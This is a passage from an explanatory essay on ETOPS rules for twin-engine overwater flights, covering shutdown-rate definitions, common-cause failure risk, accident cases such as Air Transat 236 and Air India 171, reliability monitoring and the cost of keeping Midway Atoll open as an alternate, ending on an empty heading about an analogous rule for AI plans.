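The numbers support this while the fleet is small. At a rate of 0.085 with two-hour diversions, the simple engine formula gives one double failure in about 35 million flight hours, and the whole fleet had flown only about 30,000 hours when the rate peaked. But the reporting system relies on failures on passenger flights to reveal faults, so the risk grows if the fleet expands faster than engineers can fix them. The FAA suggested that manufacturers with high production rates might find it cheaper to wait for the service record.

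### Accelerated approval for airlines

An airline can also seek accelerated approval, which lets it start with diversions of up to 180 minutes on a twin it has never flown, as long as the type already has its own approval. The airline shows that its procedures work instead of accumulating months of experience.

An airline applies six months before it plans to start ETOPS flights. It describes each procedure, such as monitoring oil consumption, checking the aircraft before departure or choosing alternates, and states who is responsible and how it will find and correct weaknesses. It then has to show that each procedure works, either through documents and analysis or by using it on real flights. Those flights can be on another aircraft type, even one with four engines, if the differences don't matter for the procedure. The airline can therefore practise ETOPS maintenance and dispatch on routes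 that don't require them.

The FAA and the airline review progress at agreed milestones, normally until at least six months after ETOPS flights begin. Before final approval, FAA staff observe one or more validation flights on the proposed routes. Europe has a similar scheme, also for diversions of up to 180 minutes, but its regulator decides whether a validation flight is necessary.

By 2008 the FAA reported that it had granted most ETOPS approvals under these guidelines since introducing them. A year of shutdown data from a small airline proves very little, so approving airlines this way is less of a concession than it may seem. Checking whether mechanics follow the right steps when they close an oil line gives more direct evidence about mistakes like the one with the shipping cap. But it can't show how well the airline will keep following those steps after the inspectors leave, which is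 one reason to continue the reviews after approval.

### What counts as a shutdown?

All these rates depend on which events regulators count. The FAA and EASA largely agree:

| Event | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| The crew shut down an engine in flight | Counts | Counts |
| A pilot briefly switches an engine off and on, and it then runs normally | Counts | Counts |
| An engine goes out and immediately relights itself | Does not count | Does not count |
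| An engine fails after the take-off decision speed but before lift-off | Does not count | Counts |
| An engine keeps running but does not give the thrust the crew want | Does not count | Does not count |

United and Continental worried that the FAA's proposed definition would count events in which the crew never shut the engine down. The FAA agreed to exclude automatic relights, because in those cases the control system is working as certified. It still counts events in which a pilot cycles the switch by hand, typically to clear disturbed airflow through the engine. As a result, better automation can lower the official shutdown rate even if engines go out just as often.

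The FAA said it excluded take-off failures before lift-off to settle past disagreements. In Europe, the count starts at the decision speed, beyond which the crew would normally continue the take-off. Neither choice matters much for a failure in mid-ocean, but the same fleet could have slightly different rates under the two systems.

Boeing argued that the in-flight shutdown rate should use only hours in flight, while the FAA uses engine-hours, which include time running on the ground. If engines ran on the ground for 20 minutes of every two hours, a reported rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would be 0.024 per 1,000 hours in flight. The FAA kept engine-hours because the industry already had ways of tracking them when ETOPS began in 1985, and everyone understood the method.

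The most serious objection concerns an engine that is stuck at idle or otherwise gives no useful thrust. Some people in the industry argued that this should count as a shutdown, since the aircraft has to finish the flight on the other engine. The FAA declined because the crew had not physically shut the engine down, and because the agency had never counted these events before.

Consistency is a fair reason to keep the definition. The target rates came from data collected under the old method, so counting more events would make engines look worse even if their reliability hadn't changed. An idling engine may also still supply electrical and hydraulic power. But the rate is meant to estimate the chance of losing thrust from both engines, and for that purpose an engine stuck at idle has failed. The definition also gives an airline close to its limit a reason to prefer that crews leave a malfunctioning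 engine running.

Regulators reduce this problem by collecting the information separately. The 777 special conditions treated any source of lost thrust found in testing as seriously as a source of shutdowns. EASA requires reports of engines that fail to give the desired thrust, and its assessment of an engine type includes cases in which the crew throttled back. An engine left at idle is therefore not counted in the official shutdown rate in Europe, but EASA should still receive a report of it.

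## Which failures does the engine calculation leave out?

The engine formula squares the shutdown rate, which is correct only if one engine's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. But both engines burn the same fuel and fly through the same air, and the same mechanics have often worked on both. A problem with any of these can stop both engines at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Such failures are rare, but they can easily be the larger risk, because the formula puts the chance of two unrelated failures at only about one in 52 million flights.

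The FAA did not hide that its 2003 case for dropping the engine-based limit covered only independent failures. Its working group paired the engine model with a safety analysis of the aircraft's other systems and a review of how airlines operate. But the 0.01 threshold came from the engine model, which leaves out failures with a shared cause.

### Adding a shared cause

Let b be the share of engine shutdowns whose cause also stops the other engine. The chance of a first shutdown on a flight is 2 × r × T, so shared causes add a risk of about:

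2 × r × T × b

The eight-hour flight used earlier has a 0.00032 chance of a first shutdown. If one shutdown in 1,000 has a shared cause, the added risk is 3.2 in 10 million.

Shared and independent causes contribute equally to the risk of losing both engines when b = r × D. With r = 0.00002 per hour and a three-hour diversion, b is 0.00006. Shared causes are therefore the bigger danger if they stop both engines in more than about one shutdown in 17,000.

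| Share of shutdowns that take both engines | Chance of losing both, three-hour diversion | Chance of losing both, one-hour diversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 52 million | 1 in 156 million |
| 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 39 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 3.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 311,000 | 1 in 312,000 |

The added term does not depend on the diversion time D. If all failures are independent, cutting the diversion from three hours to one removes two-thirds of the risk. If one shutdown in 1,000 has a shared cause, the same cut removes only about 4%. The 4% figure applies only if the shared cause stops both engines at nearly the same time. If the second engine lasts another hour, as it can with a slow leak, a nearer airport helps.

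Shared causes also matter more as engines become more reliable. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the independent risk to a quarter but the shared risk only to a half, so the break-even share falls to 3 in 100,000. The actual share of shutdowns with shared causes may also rise if engineers find ordinary faults easier to eliminate than shared ones.

If each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours of running, and one in every 1,000 shutdowns has a cause that also stops the other engine, shared causes would add 40 double failures per billion flying hours. The European target for double failures from independent causes is 3 per billion.

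### Sprey's criticism

Defense Daily made this argument against the 2002 working group's report, using figures from the statistician Pierre Sprey. Defense Daily assumed that one shutdown in 1,000 had a shared cause and put the chance of losing both engines at about 3.2 in 100,000, roughly 1,668 times what it would be if the engines failed independently.

The printed figure, 32.019 in a million, is too high by a factor of 100. If one engine failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the risk on an eight-hour flight is about 3.2 in 10 million, roughly 17 times the risk from independent failures. The formula gives exactly the printed figure if one failure in ten has a shared cause.

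The printed figure is far too high. With 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, it would mean about 12 double engine losses a year, compared with about one every eight years under the corrected figure.

Sprey's point holds after the correction, because a 17-fold increase is still large. The article was also right that extra engines offer little protection, because a cause that stops two engines can often stop four.

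### When every engine stopped

On 5 May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011, a three-engine jet, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. Overnight, mechanics had replaced a part in the oil system of each engine and left off the rubber seals. Oil leaked out in flight. The crew shut down one engine while descending towards Nassau and turned back to Miami, where the weather was better. Within about 20 minutes the other two engines had stopped. The crew restarted the first engine at about 4,000 feet and landed safely.

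The route was only about 160 nautical miles long, so no plausible diversion limit would have changed it. Landing at Nassau might have helped, since the aircraft was close when the first engine lost oil. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the mechanics, but also their supervisors and the airline's management, which had not dealt effectively with similar mistakes before.

Two months later an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel over central Canada. Its fuel gauges were not working, so staff measured the fuel by hand, then converted litres to weight using the figure for pounds instead of kilograms. The flight needed 22,300 kg and left with about 10,100 kg. The crew glided to a former air force base at Gimli, Manitoba, and all 69 people on board survived. This flight, too, was over land and well within an hour of an airport. An accurate fuel check would have prevented the emergency.

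Volcanic ash has stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 at least twice. A British Airways aircraft flew into ash from Mount Galunggung in Indonesia in June 1982, and a KLM aircraft flew into ash from Mount Redoubt in Alaska in December 1989. Both crews glided down out of the ash, restarted their engines and landed. A closer airport would have mattered only if the engines had stayed off and the airport was within gliding range. Warning crews about ash and routing flights around it is better protection.

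Air Transat Flight 236 is the case closest to what the ETOPS rules were written for. On 24 August 2001, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board. During an engine change, mechanics had fitted mismatched hydraulic and fuel pipes, which rubbed together until the fuel pipe split. The crew saw that one wing held less fuel than the other and opened a valve to balance them, which fed fuel from the good side into the leak. The right engine stopped, and the left engine stopped 13 minutes later. The crew glided for 19 minutes and landed at Lajes in the Azores.

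Distance did matter in this case, because the fuel took well over an hour to run out. But the crew turned towards Lajes about 40 minutes before the last engine stopped, so the airport was probably less than an hour away by then. A 60-minute limit would have made little difference. The crew benefited more from luck, because controllers had earlier moved the flight about 60 miles south of its planned track, closer to the Azores.

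The aircraft lost its last engine at around 34,500 feet, about 65 nautical miles from Lajes, or ten minutes' flying at 400 knots. A diversion limit meant to protect an airliner that has lost all its engines would therefore have to be about ten minutes, rather than 60 or 180, and no ocean crossing could meet it.

### Both engines running, but not enough thrust

Some shared failures never appear in the shutdown rate. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 arriving at Heathrow from Beijing lost most of their thrust within seconds of each other, less than 1,000 feet above the ground. The plane landed short of the runway, and everyone on board survived. British investigators concluded that ice had built up in the fuel system during the long, cold flight and then broken loose, restricting the fuel flow to both engines.

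The aircraft had effectively lost both engines, but because they kept running, the official shutdown rate for its engine type would not have risen.

This case also shows that a long flight can itself create a hazard shared by both engines, because ice builds up over time and can make them more vulnerable together. The engine formula leaves this out because it treats every hour of cruising as equally risky.

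### Air India Flight 171

The most serious recent case happened seconds after take-off. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick crashed at Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025) gives this sequence from the flight recorder:

| Seconds after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
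| About 3 | The aircraft reaches 180 knots. Immediately afterwards, both fuel switches move from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart |
| About 8 | Both engines are below idle speed, and an emergency turbine begins supplying hydraulic power |
| About 13 | The switch for engine 1 returns to "run" |
| About 17 | The switch for engine 2 returns to "run" |
| About 26 | A pilot transmits a mayday call |
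| About 32 | The recording stops |

By the end, engine 1 had begun to recover, and engine 2 had relit but was still slowing down. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not.

The investigators have not published a cause, and India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told Parliament that their preliminary report contains no conclusion. In 2018 the FAA issued a bulletin about fuel switches on some Boeing 737s whose locking feature was disengaged, and the 787 uses a similar design. The bulletin was advisory, and Air India did not carry out the suggested inspections. The aircraft's records show no fuel-switch defect since 2023, and the report recommended no action for operators of the 787 or its engines.

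Boeing's later examination of a fuel switch does not settle the matter, because it followed a pilot's complaint about a different Air India 787 in February 2026. *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the examination found no abnormality and that the complete control module was still being inspected. *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court the accident investigation was almost finished and asked for two to three more weeks. The final report was not yet public.

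A diversion limit could not have helped regardless of what moved the switches, because the aircraft hit a building 0.9 nautical miles from the end of the runway.

### How regulators deal with shared causes

Regulators try to block shared causes one at a time, through design and procedure, without putting a number on them.

The most direct rule is that US airlines flying ETOPS routes generally may not work on the same system for both engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could disable that system. When they cannot avoid this, a different mechanic must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must directly supervise a single mechanic. A qualified person must also test the work on the ground, and in flight if the airline's programme requires it.

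This makes it less likely that one person will repeat a mistake, but both jobs can still go wrong for the same reason. At Eastern, two mechanics shared the work, and both fitted parts that came from the same stock and had no seals. Two people can also follow the same faulty manual. The ground test may therefore be the more valuable part of the rule, since a proper engine run could have revealed the leak no matter who caused it.

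The Eastern aircraft would not come under this rule today because it had three engines. The FAA exempts larger aircraft on the grounds that they have engines to spare. That reasoning is good for independent failures but much weaker for a maintenance mistake that mechanics can repeat on every engine, as happened at Eastern.

Other maintenance rules are meant to catch trouble before it stops an engine. Airlines must check ETOPS aircraft before departure, track how much oil each engine uses, and monitor engine readings for signs of deterioration. These checks work well for gradual problems but can miss a seal that fails only once the aircraft is in the air.

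Maintenance mistakes don't always show up early in a flight, when the aircraft is usually still near an airport. Defense Daily reported that a Malaysia Airlines 777 lost oil from both engines hours after take-off in December 1999. A Singapore Airlines 777 had a similar problem with one engine a few days later.

The 2007 rule also added three design requirements that were not in the earlier guidance. They cover the pressure and flow of fuel to the engines, low-fuel warnings, and the design of engine oil tanks. The fuel warning must come while the aircraft can still complete a diversion, and it must allow for a leak or for fuel in the wrong tank. A badly fitted cap must not cause the oil tank to lose a dangerous amount of oil.

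A warning like this could have helped the Air Transat crew, who spent time trying to understand what was happening to their fuel. It might not have helped the Air Canada crew, because their gauges were blank and they had entered the wrong fuel weight into the flight computer.

However, for diversions of up to 180 minutes, the FAA excused twins with existing type certificates from all three requirements. An A330 like Air Transat's could therefore keep crossing the Atlantic without the new warning. The exemption avoided expensive changes to aircraft already in service, but the problem had just occurred in one of those aircraft.

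### Can anyone measure the shared risk?

The engine shutdown rate doesn't measure how often failures coincide. For the same flying hours, a fleet in which 100 flights each lost one engine has the same rate as a fleet in which 50 flights each lost both. Regulators would have to count double failures separately, and there are very few of them.

If ETOPS traffic grew steadily from 1985 to reach 1,000 flights a day in 2004, airlines made roughly 3.5 million ETOPS flights in that time. At eight hours per flight and 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, about 1,100 of those flights would have had an engine shutdown. Defense Daily names two twin-engine jets on long overwater routes that lost power in both engines in 2001. One was the Air Transat flight. The other was a United 767 that briefly lost both engines while climbing out of Hawaii, before its crew restarted them and turned back.

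Two events in 1,100 is a share of about 1.8 in 1,000. With so few events, the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 6 in 1,000. Even the low end is more than three times the level at which shared causes become the larger risk.

This estimate is fragile. Growth was probably not steady, and there may have been other double failures, which would raise the share. But the United engines recovered almost at once, and without that flight the low end falls to about 2 in 100,000, below the break-even level. The record makes it likely that shared causes dominate but doesn't prove it.

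Showing that they do *not* dominate would be much harder. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 6 shutdowns in 100,000 involve both engines, regulators would need to see about 50,000 shutdowns without a double failure. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that requires 2.5 billion engine-hours. A fleet making 1,000 eight-hour flights a day would need more than 400 years to accumulate that many.

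So regulators have little choice but to rely on design and procedure. They can check whether two mechanics did the work, whether a fuel warning operates and whether one fault can cut off fuel to both engines. But they can't convert the results into a probability and add it to the engine formula. The formula's "one in a billion" is best understood as the risk that remains if all the shared causes have been dealt with.

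### What actually causes diversions

Engine problems also cause only a minority of diversions. The 2002 working group attributed about half of all diversions to non-technical reasons, such as illness or violent passengers, about a quarter to technical faults unrelated to the engines, and about a quarter to the engines.

Later medical data are consistent with this. Peterson and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, studied nearly 12,000 medical emergencies at five airlines. They found one emergency in every 604 flights, and about 7% of these led to a diversion, or roughly one medical diversion per 8,300 flights. By comparison, a twin on a two-hour flight has an engine shutdown about once in 25,000 flights at a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours.

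The share of diversions caused by engines may well have fallen since 2002. If engine diversions halved and the others stayed the same, engines would now cause about one in seven.

Shorter diversions would help some sick passengers. MedAire, which gives airlines medical advice by radio and telephone, handled about 10,000 emergencies for 42 airlines in a single year, and half happened around the middle of the flight. Only about one in ten involved the heart. MedAire's chief executive, Joan Sullivan Garrett, said it can be better to continue if the alternate airport has no suitable hospital. Distance to a runway is therefore only a rough measure of distance to treatment, especially on remote islands.

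Technical faults other than engine failures can also get worse with time or affect several systems together. Defense Daily mentions Boeing 757s and 767s on which trapped water froze in the flight controls and jammed them until the crew descended into warmer air. The engine shutdown rate and the number of engines can't be used to predict problems like this.

### Fire

Fire is the hardest of these failures to fit into a diversion limit, because it can destroy an aircraft within minutes. On 2 September 1998, the crew of a Swissair MD-11 flying off Nova Scotia noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit. The aircraft crashed about 21 minutes later, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators concluded that the crew could not have landed at Halifax in time even if they had started an emergency descent at the first sign of trouble.

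The times were similar in two more recent cases. A UPS Boeing 747 freighter crashed near Dubai in September 2010 about 29 minutes after its first fire warning, and an Asiana 747 freighter crashed off South Korea in July 2011 less than 20 minutes after the crew reported a fire. All three aircraft had more than two engines. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 160 nautical miles in 20 minutes, with no time left to descend and line up with a runway.

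Cargo fire suppression helps only with fires in the holds it protects. The Swissair fire started above the cockpit ceiling, where there was no suppression system. Smoke can also leave the crew unable to fly the plane before the flames reach anything vital. Paul Halfpenny, a retired aerospace engineer, calculated that even a small continuous fire could reduce cockpit visibility to less than four inches with the ventilation at maximum. To stop an electrical fire, the crew may have to switch off equipment they need for flying in cloud.

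A cargo fire and an engine failure can also have the same cause. The planning rules for fire suppression assume that the two won't coincide, but an engine that breaks apart can throw hot metal into a cargo hold and start a fire. The working group recognised this risk and noted that the fragments would also pierce the hold's lining. The extinguishing agent could then leak out, so a system designed to last longer might give no extra protection.

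It is less clear how often crews face a dangerous fire. Defense Daily reports one smoke incident per 8,750 hours, which would make smoke about three times as common as an engine shutdown on a twin with a rate of 0.02. The same article cites a review of US reports for 2001 by Jim Shaw, an airline pilot, who found about one precautionary landing for smoke or fire every day and a half. US airlines flew roughly 18 million hours that year, which works out to about one such landing per 74,000 hours. Both figures can be right only if most smoke incidents were too minor to force a landing, or if the reports missed many of them.

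Most smoke events end safely however far away the nearest airport is, and a few are fatal even close to one. A shorter diversion-time limit helps with the fires in between, which the crew or the suppression system can hold back for an hour or two but not indefinitely. For the fastest fires, safety depends on keeping flammable material and damaged wiring out of the aircraft.

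## What happens when reliability falls or an alternate airport closes?

An ETOPS approval depends on reliable engines and open alternate airports, and both can change after the regulator grants it. Regulators monitor engine reliability continuously and can shorten or withdraw a diversion limit. Nobody has a comparable duty to keep the airports open, and one of the few alternates in the central Pacific is wearing out.

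### Watching the shutdown rate

Manufacturers calculate the engine shutdown rate for all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine, known as the world fleet. Each airline calculates the rate for its own aircraft. Both use a 12-month rolling average. Each month they add the latest shutdowns and engine-hours and drop those from the same month a year earlier.

Under section 21.4 of the US rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, manufacturers report to the FAA every month on engine shutdowns, shutdown rates and the airlines that use the aircraft for ETOPS. The FAA can let them report quarterly if the shutdown rate stays within the limit. Manufacturers must investigate any shutdown caused by their design and send airlines the service information needed to keep the worldwide shutdown rate down.

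| Diversion time | World-fleet limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline rate that triggers a full review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once all airlines have made the required fixes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes, or 207 in the North Pacific | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Longer | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* requires an airline to tell the FAA within 96 hours about a shutdown, a diversion caused by a fault, a loss of fuel or an engine that would not produce the thrust the crew wanted. The airline must therefore report an engine stuck at idle, even though the shutdown rate leaves it out. It must find the cause of each event, and the FAA must accept the fix. If its 12-month shutdown rate goes above the trigger, the airline must do a full review for shared causes and report on it within 30 days.

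Investigating each shutdown probably matters more than tracking the average, which changes slowly. Suppose 500 twins each fly ten hours a day with a shutdown rate of 0.005, or about 1.5 shutdowns a month. If a new fault suddenly quadruples the rate, there will be about six a month, but the 12-month average will take four months to reach 0.01 because it will still include eight months at the old rate. By then about 24 engines will have shut down. Engineers who examine each one have a good chance of spotting the common fault much sooner.

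### Why a high rate does not end an approval

The FAA gives several reasons for not revoking an airline's approval on the rate alone. The manufacturer may not have issued a fix, or the airline may not have installed it yet. The airline's own procedures may be causing shutdowns without anyone realising, or the airline may have been unlucky.

One engine shutdown can keep a small airline above the limit for a year, so withdrawing its approval could punish it for a problem that mechanics fixed the next day.

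The FAA therefore acts in stages. If further shutdowns suggest that the airline's fixes are not working, the FAA investigates, allowing for the time a small fleet needs to bring its shutdown rate down. If it finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's ETOPS programme, it can shorten the diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline corrects the problem.

ALPA asked how far a rate would have to rise above the target before the FAA acted, and what would happen then. The FAA set figures for starting a review but none for withdrawing an approval. With so little data, judgement works better than a fixed number, but it also makes it easier for an airline that needs the approval for many of its routes to pressure the FAA.

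For a whole aircraft type, the FAA's strongest tool is an airworthiness directive. When the worldwide shutdown rate rises above the target, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. If their response leaves an unsafe condition, the FAA can order a repair or withdraw the type's ETOPS approval. It can also order several repairs together when no single fault is dangerous but the combined shutdown rate is too high.

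General Electric objected that FAA guidance did not treat a rate below two shutdowns per 10,000 flights as unsafe. The FAA replied that the guidance was only advisory. That threshold would also have suited ETOPS poorly, because it is based on flights instead of hours. On two-hour flights, it would allow 0.1 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, five times the limit for 180-minute diversions.

### The Boeing 787 and the Trent 1000

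In April 2018 an FAA directive cut the diversion limit from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with the Package C version of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engine. Several of these engines had failed over the previous year because of broken blades and seals, and inspectors kept finding cracked blades in others.

The new concern was the blades in the second stage of the intermediate-pressure compressor, which squeezes air entering the engine core. Every blade has natural frequencies at which it vibrates strongly. Rolls-Royce found that, at high thrust and in certain combinations of temperature and altitude, the airflow made these blades vibrate at one of those frequencies. This gradually fatigued the metal until a blade could crack and break off, shutting down the engine.

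An engine doesn't need that much thrust in ordinary cruise. But when one engine fails, the crew normally set the other to maximum continuous thrust and may leave it there for hours. A long diversion could therefore put the surviving engine in the same conditions that damaged its blades. If some blades were already cracked, the engine might not last until the aircraft reached an airport.

If the second engine is k times as likely to fail when it works alone, the simple formula for losing both engines becomes:

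2 × k × r² × T × D

Cutting the diversion time D from 330 minutes to 140 offsets a k of about 2.4. The real benefit was probably greater, because fatigue builds up and the last hour at high thrust is more dangerous than the first.

A good shutdown rate could not have ruled out this problem. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet averages one shutdown every 100,000 engine-hours. Even if every shutdown led to a three-hour diversion, engines would spend only three of those 100,000 hours running alone. The rules require airlines to monitor whether each engine could complete a long diversion within its limits, such as those on rotor speed and exhaust temperature. But an engine can be within all those limits while vibration is destroying its blades.

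At 400 knots, a plane covers about 930 nautical miles in 140 minutes, compared with 2,200 in 330 minutes. The area within reach of each airport therefore shrank by more than 80%. North Atlantic flights could mostly continue, and the crossing from St John's to Shannon in the earlier example would have been legal even without Keflavik. A direct flight from San Francisco to Honolulu would not have been legal, since its midpoint is about 150 minutes from the nearest runway. Nor would the far southern routes that had justified a 330-minute limit.

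Airlines also could not fly 787s that were waiting for inspections or replacement engines, so some leased other aircraft. Rolls-Royce redesigned the compressor blade, and European regulators certified the new version at the end of 2018. Airlines then had to fit it engine by engine. Replacing the old blades removed the reason for the 140-minute limit, which a year of trouble-free flights with them could not have done.

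### The Airbus A320neo

Two months earlier, in February 2018, EASA had also restricted the Airbus A320neo after some of its Pratt & Whitney engines shut down in flight or forced crews to abandon take-offs. The suspect engines all had a recent design change at the rear of the high-pressure compressor. EASA's emergency directive allowed aircraft with two suspect engines only three more flights. Aircraft with one could keep flying, but not on ETOPS routes.

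The engine formula shows why a second suspect engine mattered so much. If a suspect engine is 100 times as likely to fail as a normal one, an aircraft with one suspect engine is 100 times as likely to lose both engines as an aircraft with none, and an aircraft with two is 10,000 times as likely. India's regulator was more cautious and in March grounded A320neos with even one suspect engine.

The Trent 1000 problem got worse during a diversion, so shortening the diversion limit addressed it directly. The A320neo's engines could fail in ordinary use, sometimes on the runway, and a shorter limit would have done little to protect an aircraft with two affected engines. Banning ETOPS was also less disruptive for the A320neo because airlines mostly use it on short routes. In both cases, regulators acted on what engineers had learned about a particular part, without waiting for a 12-month average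 to exceed a threshold.

### Midway Atoll

Engineers can redesign a faulty engine part, but a mid-ocean alternate airport has to be on an island. Midway Atoll is about 1,300 miles north-west of Honolulu and has a 7,800-foot runway called Henderson Field. The Airport/Facility Directory's *Midway Atoll* lists it as open only for ETOPS and approved flights. Its fire cover is at the lowest American level, which is meant for aircraft less than half as long as a Boeing 777.

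The US Navy ran Midway until the mid-1990s, then handed it to the Fish and Wildlife Service as a wildlife refuge. According to AIN's *Midway Atoll ops cut to the bone* (2008), a private company, Midway Phoenix, operated the airport from 1996 and maintained it to the federal standard for certified airports. Charter flights served a small resort hotel. The company left in 2002 and the charters ended. The Service was reportedly keeping the field open only for its own needs.

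By January 2004 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had run out of money for the Midway airfield. The Interior Department had found enough to keep it open through the month, with support from the FAA, the Coast Guard and the weather and ocean agency NOAA, as the Service announced in *Midway Atoll Airfield to Remain Open through January*. On 6 January, about three weeks before the planned closure, a Continental Airlines Boeing 777 with 279 passengers landed there with engine trouble. The Department of Transportation then provided $3.2 million to keep the field open until the end of September, according to AVweb's *Midway Funded Through Sept. 30*.

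Funding for the next few months did not solve the longer-term problem. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2019) completed a plan to replace about 5,720 feet of the eroded 1957 seawall that protects the runway from the ocean. Seawall repairs were still outstanding seven years later. In July 2026 the FAA asked airlines and the public what would happen if they could no longer use Midway as an ETOPS alternate. The FAA's *Request for Comments on Midway Atoll Airport/Henderson Airfield (MDY)* says the airfield will need major work in three to five years to stay certified and usable for ETOPS.

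*Airlines Seek to Preserve Midway Atoll Airport for Pacific Operations* (Walsh, 2026) reports that that work would cost more than $100 million. The FAA currently gives Midway $2.5 million a year, and the Fish and Wildlife Service adds $2.6 million for maintenance. The total is close to the rate of spending in 2004, when $3.2 million covered eight months, but prices have risen by more than two-thirds since then.

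The FAA did not propose closing Midway. It extended the comment deadline by two weeks, to 22 September, and had not announced a decision by the end of that month.

### What airlines would lose

United told the FAA that it relies on Midway in planning more than 8,000 flights a year, and that all airlines combined rely on it for about 44,000, according to ABC News' *Flyers worldwide may see higher prices if this remote airport is closed* (2026). United said losing the airport would cost it more than $21.75 million and might force it to cut routes. Alaska Airlines uses Midway for over 2,000 flights a year between Honolulu and Asia. Qantas expected to carry more fuel and less payload on some flights without Midway, and ch-aviation's *Qantas joins carriers backing Midway ETOPS ahead of ULR ops* reports that Japan's ZIPAIR and Canada's WestJet also want the FAA to keep it.

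Midway lies almost exactly on the direct track from Honolulu to Tokyo, so a flight on that route shows what the island contributes. Wake Island, which has a US Air Force airfield, is farther south. Suppose an airline can use only these two alternates and the airports at each end, and the aircraft flies at 400 knots on one engine.

| Alternates open | Longest diversion |
|---|---|
| Midway and Wake | 148 minutes |
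| Midway only | 164 minutes |
| Wake only | 166 minutes |
| Neither | 248 minutes |

An airline with 180-minute approval can fly the route as long as either Midway or Wake is available. Losing Midway would therefore not affect this flight on most days, but would stop it when a typhoon closed Wake or the Air Force needed its runway. Airlines for America, which represents US carriers, called Midway "valuable redundancy". Alaska Airlines said that tropical cyclones can disrupt the alternatives in Guam and the Marshall Islands, and that it needs Midway on flights from Seattle to Asia when volcanic ash or rocket launches make other airports unavailable.

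A longer diversion limit could replace some of what Midway provides. An aircraft approved for 330 minutes could legally fly from Honolulu to Tokyo without either island, provided its fire suppression lasted long enough. But at the midpoint the passengers would be more than four hours from a runway, and the longer approval would not get them there any sooner if there were a fire or a heart attack on board.

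### Adak, Wake and Russia

The US military's departure from Adak helped bring about the 207-minute limit in the North Pacific. By 2007 the FAA considered Wake abandoned too, and Canada had stopped funding its airports.

Both islands kept their runways. Alaska's state government took over Adak as a civil airport, and the Air Force still maintains Wake. But the armed forces had built these airfields for their own purposes, and airlines had used them as alternates almost for free. When the military need ended, someone else had to find a reason to pay for the airfields, and airlines had to plan around the uncertainty.

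Politics can remove alternates much faster. In early 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russia and Western countries closed their airspace to each other's airlines. United told the FAA that this had restricted its North Pacific routes and that it could no longer divert to Russian airports. Finnair's flights from Helsinki to Tokyo had crossed Siberia in less than ten hours. After the closure they went over the North Pole, which took about 13 hours and left them fewer places to land.

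The planning rules are better suited to bad weather, which usually closes one or two airports for a few hours. The Russian closure made the airports along an entire coastline unavailable at once, for years. It also made the remaining alternates, including Midway, more important.

Even an airport that is legally available may be awkward to use. In June 2023 an Air India 777 flying from Delhi to San Francisco had engine trouble and landed at Magadan in eastern Russia. Indian airlines could still fly over Russia, but the country was under American sanctions. The passengers were safe but had to wait in makeshift accommodation for a replacement aircraft.

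### Who should pay for an airport that few aircraft use?

An ordinary airport earns money from landing fees and passengers. Midway has no scheduled flights, and the 40 or so people who live there all work at the refuge. Epstein's *FAA Ponders Fate of Remote Pacific Island Airfield* describes it as the only certified airport that a US government department owns and runs without sharing it with the military. The Fish and Wildlife Service needs a runway for supplies and staff, but has little reason of its own to maintain one for a fully loaded 777.

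At least 11 commercial and military aircraft diverted to Midway between 2003 and 2021, or about one every 21 months. If the government spread the $100 million repair over 20 years and kept spending $5.1 million a year on running the field, it would spend about $10 million a year. To recover that from diverted aircraft alone, it would have to charge each one about $17 million, which would give airlines a dangerous incentive to avoid landing there in an emergency.

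Divided among the 44,000 flights whose plans rely on Midway, the same cost is about $230 a flight, or roughly a dollar a passenger on an aircraft carrying 250. United's estimate of its loss, if annual, is about $2,700 for each of its 8,000 flights. On those numbers, repairing the runway looks like good value for the airlines. United has a reason to make the loss look large, since the government currently pays, but even a tenth of the estimate would be slightly more than United's share of the cost.

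Airlines for America argued that the airport's value "should not be measured by frequency of diversions alone". This is right, because flights that never land there still benefit from shorter routes and lighter fuel loads. That benefit is also a good reason to ask the airlines operating those flights to pay.

Much of the cost now falls on people who may never cross the Pacific. The FAA's share comes from its airport grant programme, which is funded mainly by taxes on US air travel, so a family flying from Chicago to Miami helps pay for a runway that shortens a Qantas flight. The Fish and Wildlife Service's share comes from the federal budget.

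The FAA could instead charge an airline each time it names Midway on a dispatch release. Countries have shared such costs before. Under agreements from 1956, a group of countries jointly financed air traffic and weather services in Greenland and Iceland, and later recovered most of the money through a charge on flights crossing the North Atlantic.

Charging airlines that name Midway as an alternate would be fairer than the present arrangement, but it would encourage them to avoid the charge by using longer diversion limits or other islands. As some dropped out, the rest would have to pay more, and those that had stopped paying could still land there in an emergency. A small charge on every flight through the region would be harder to avoid. It would also make sense on safety grounds, because a captain with a fire on board may need Midway whether or not the dispatcher listed it.

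## What would a comparable rule for approving AI plans have to specify?

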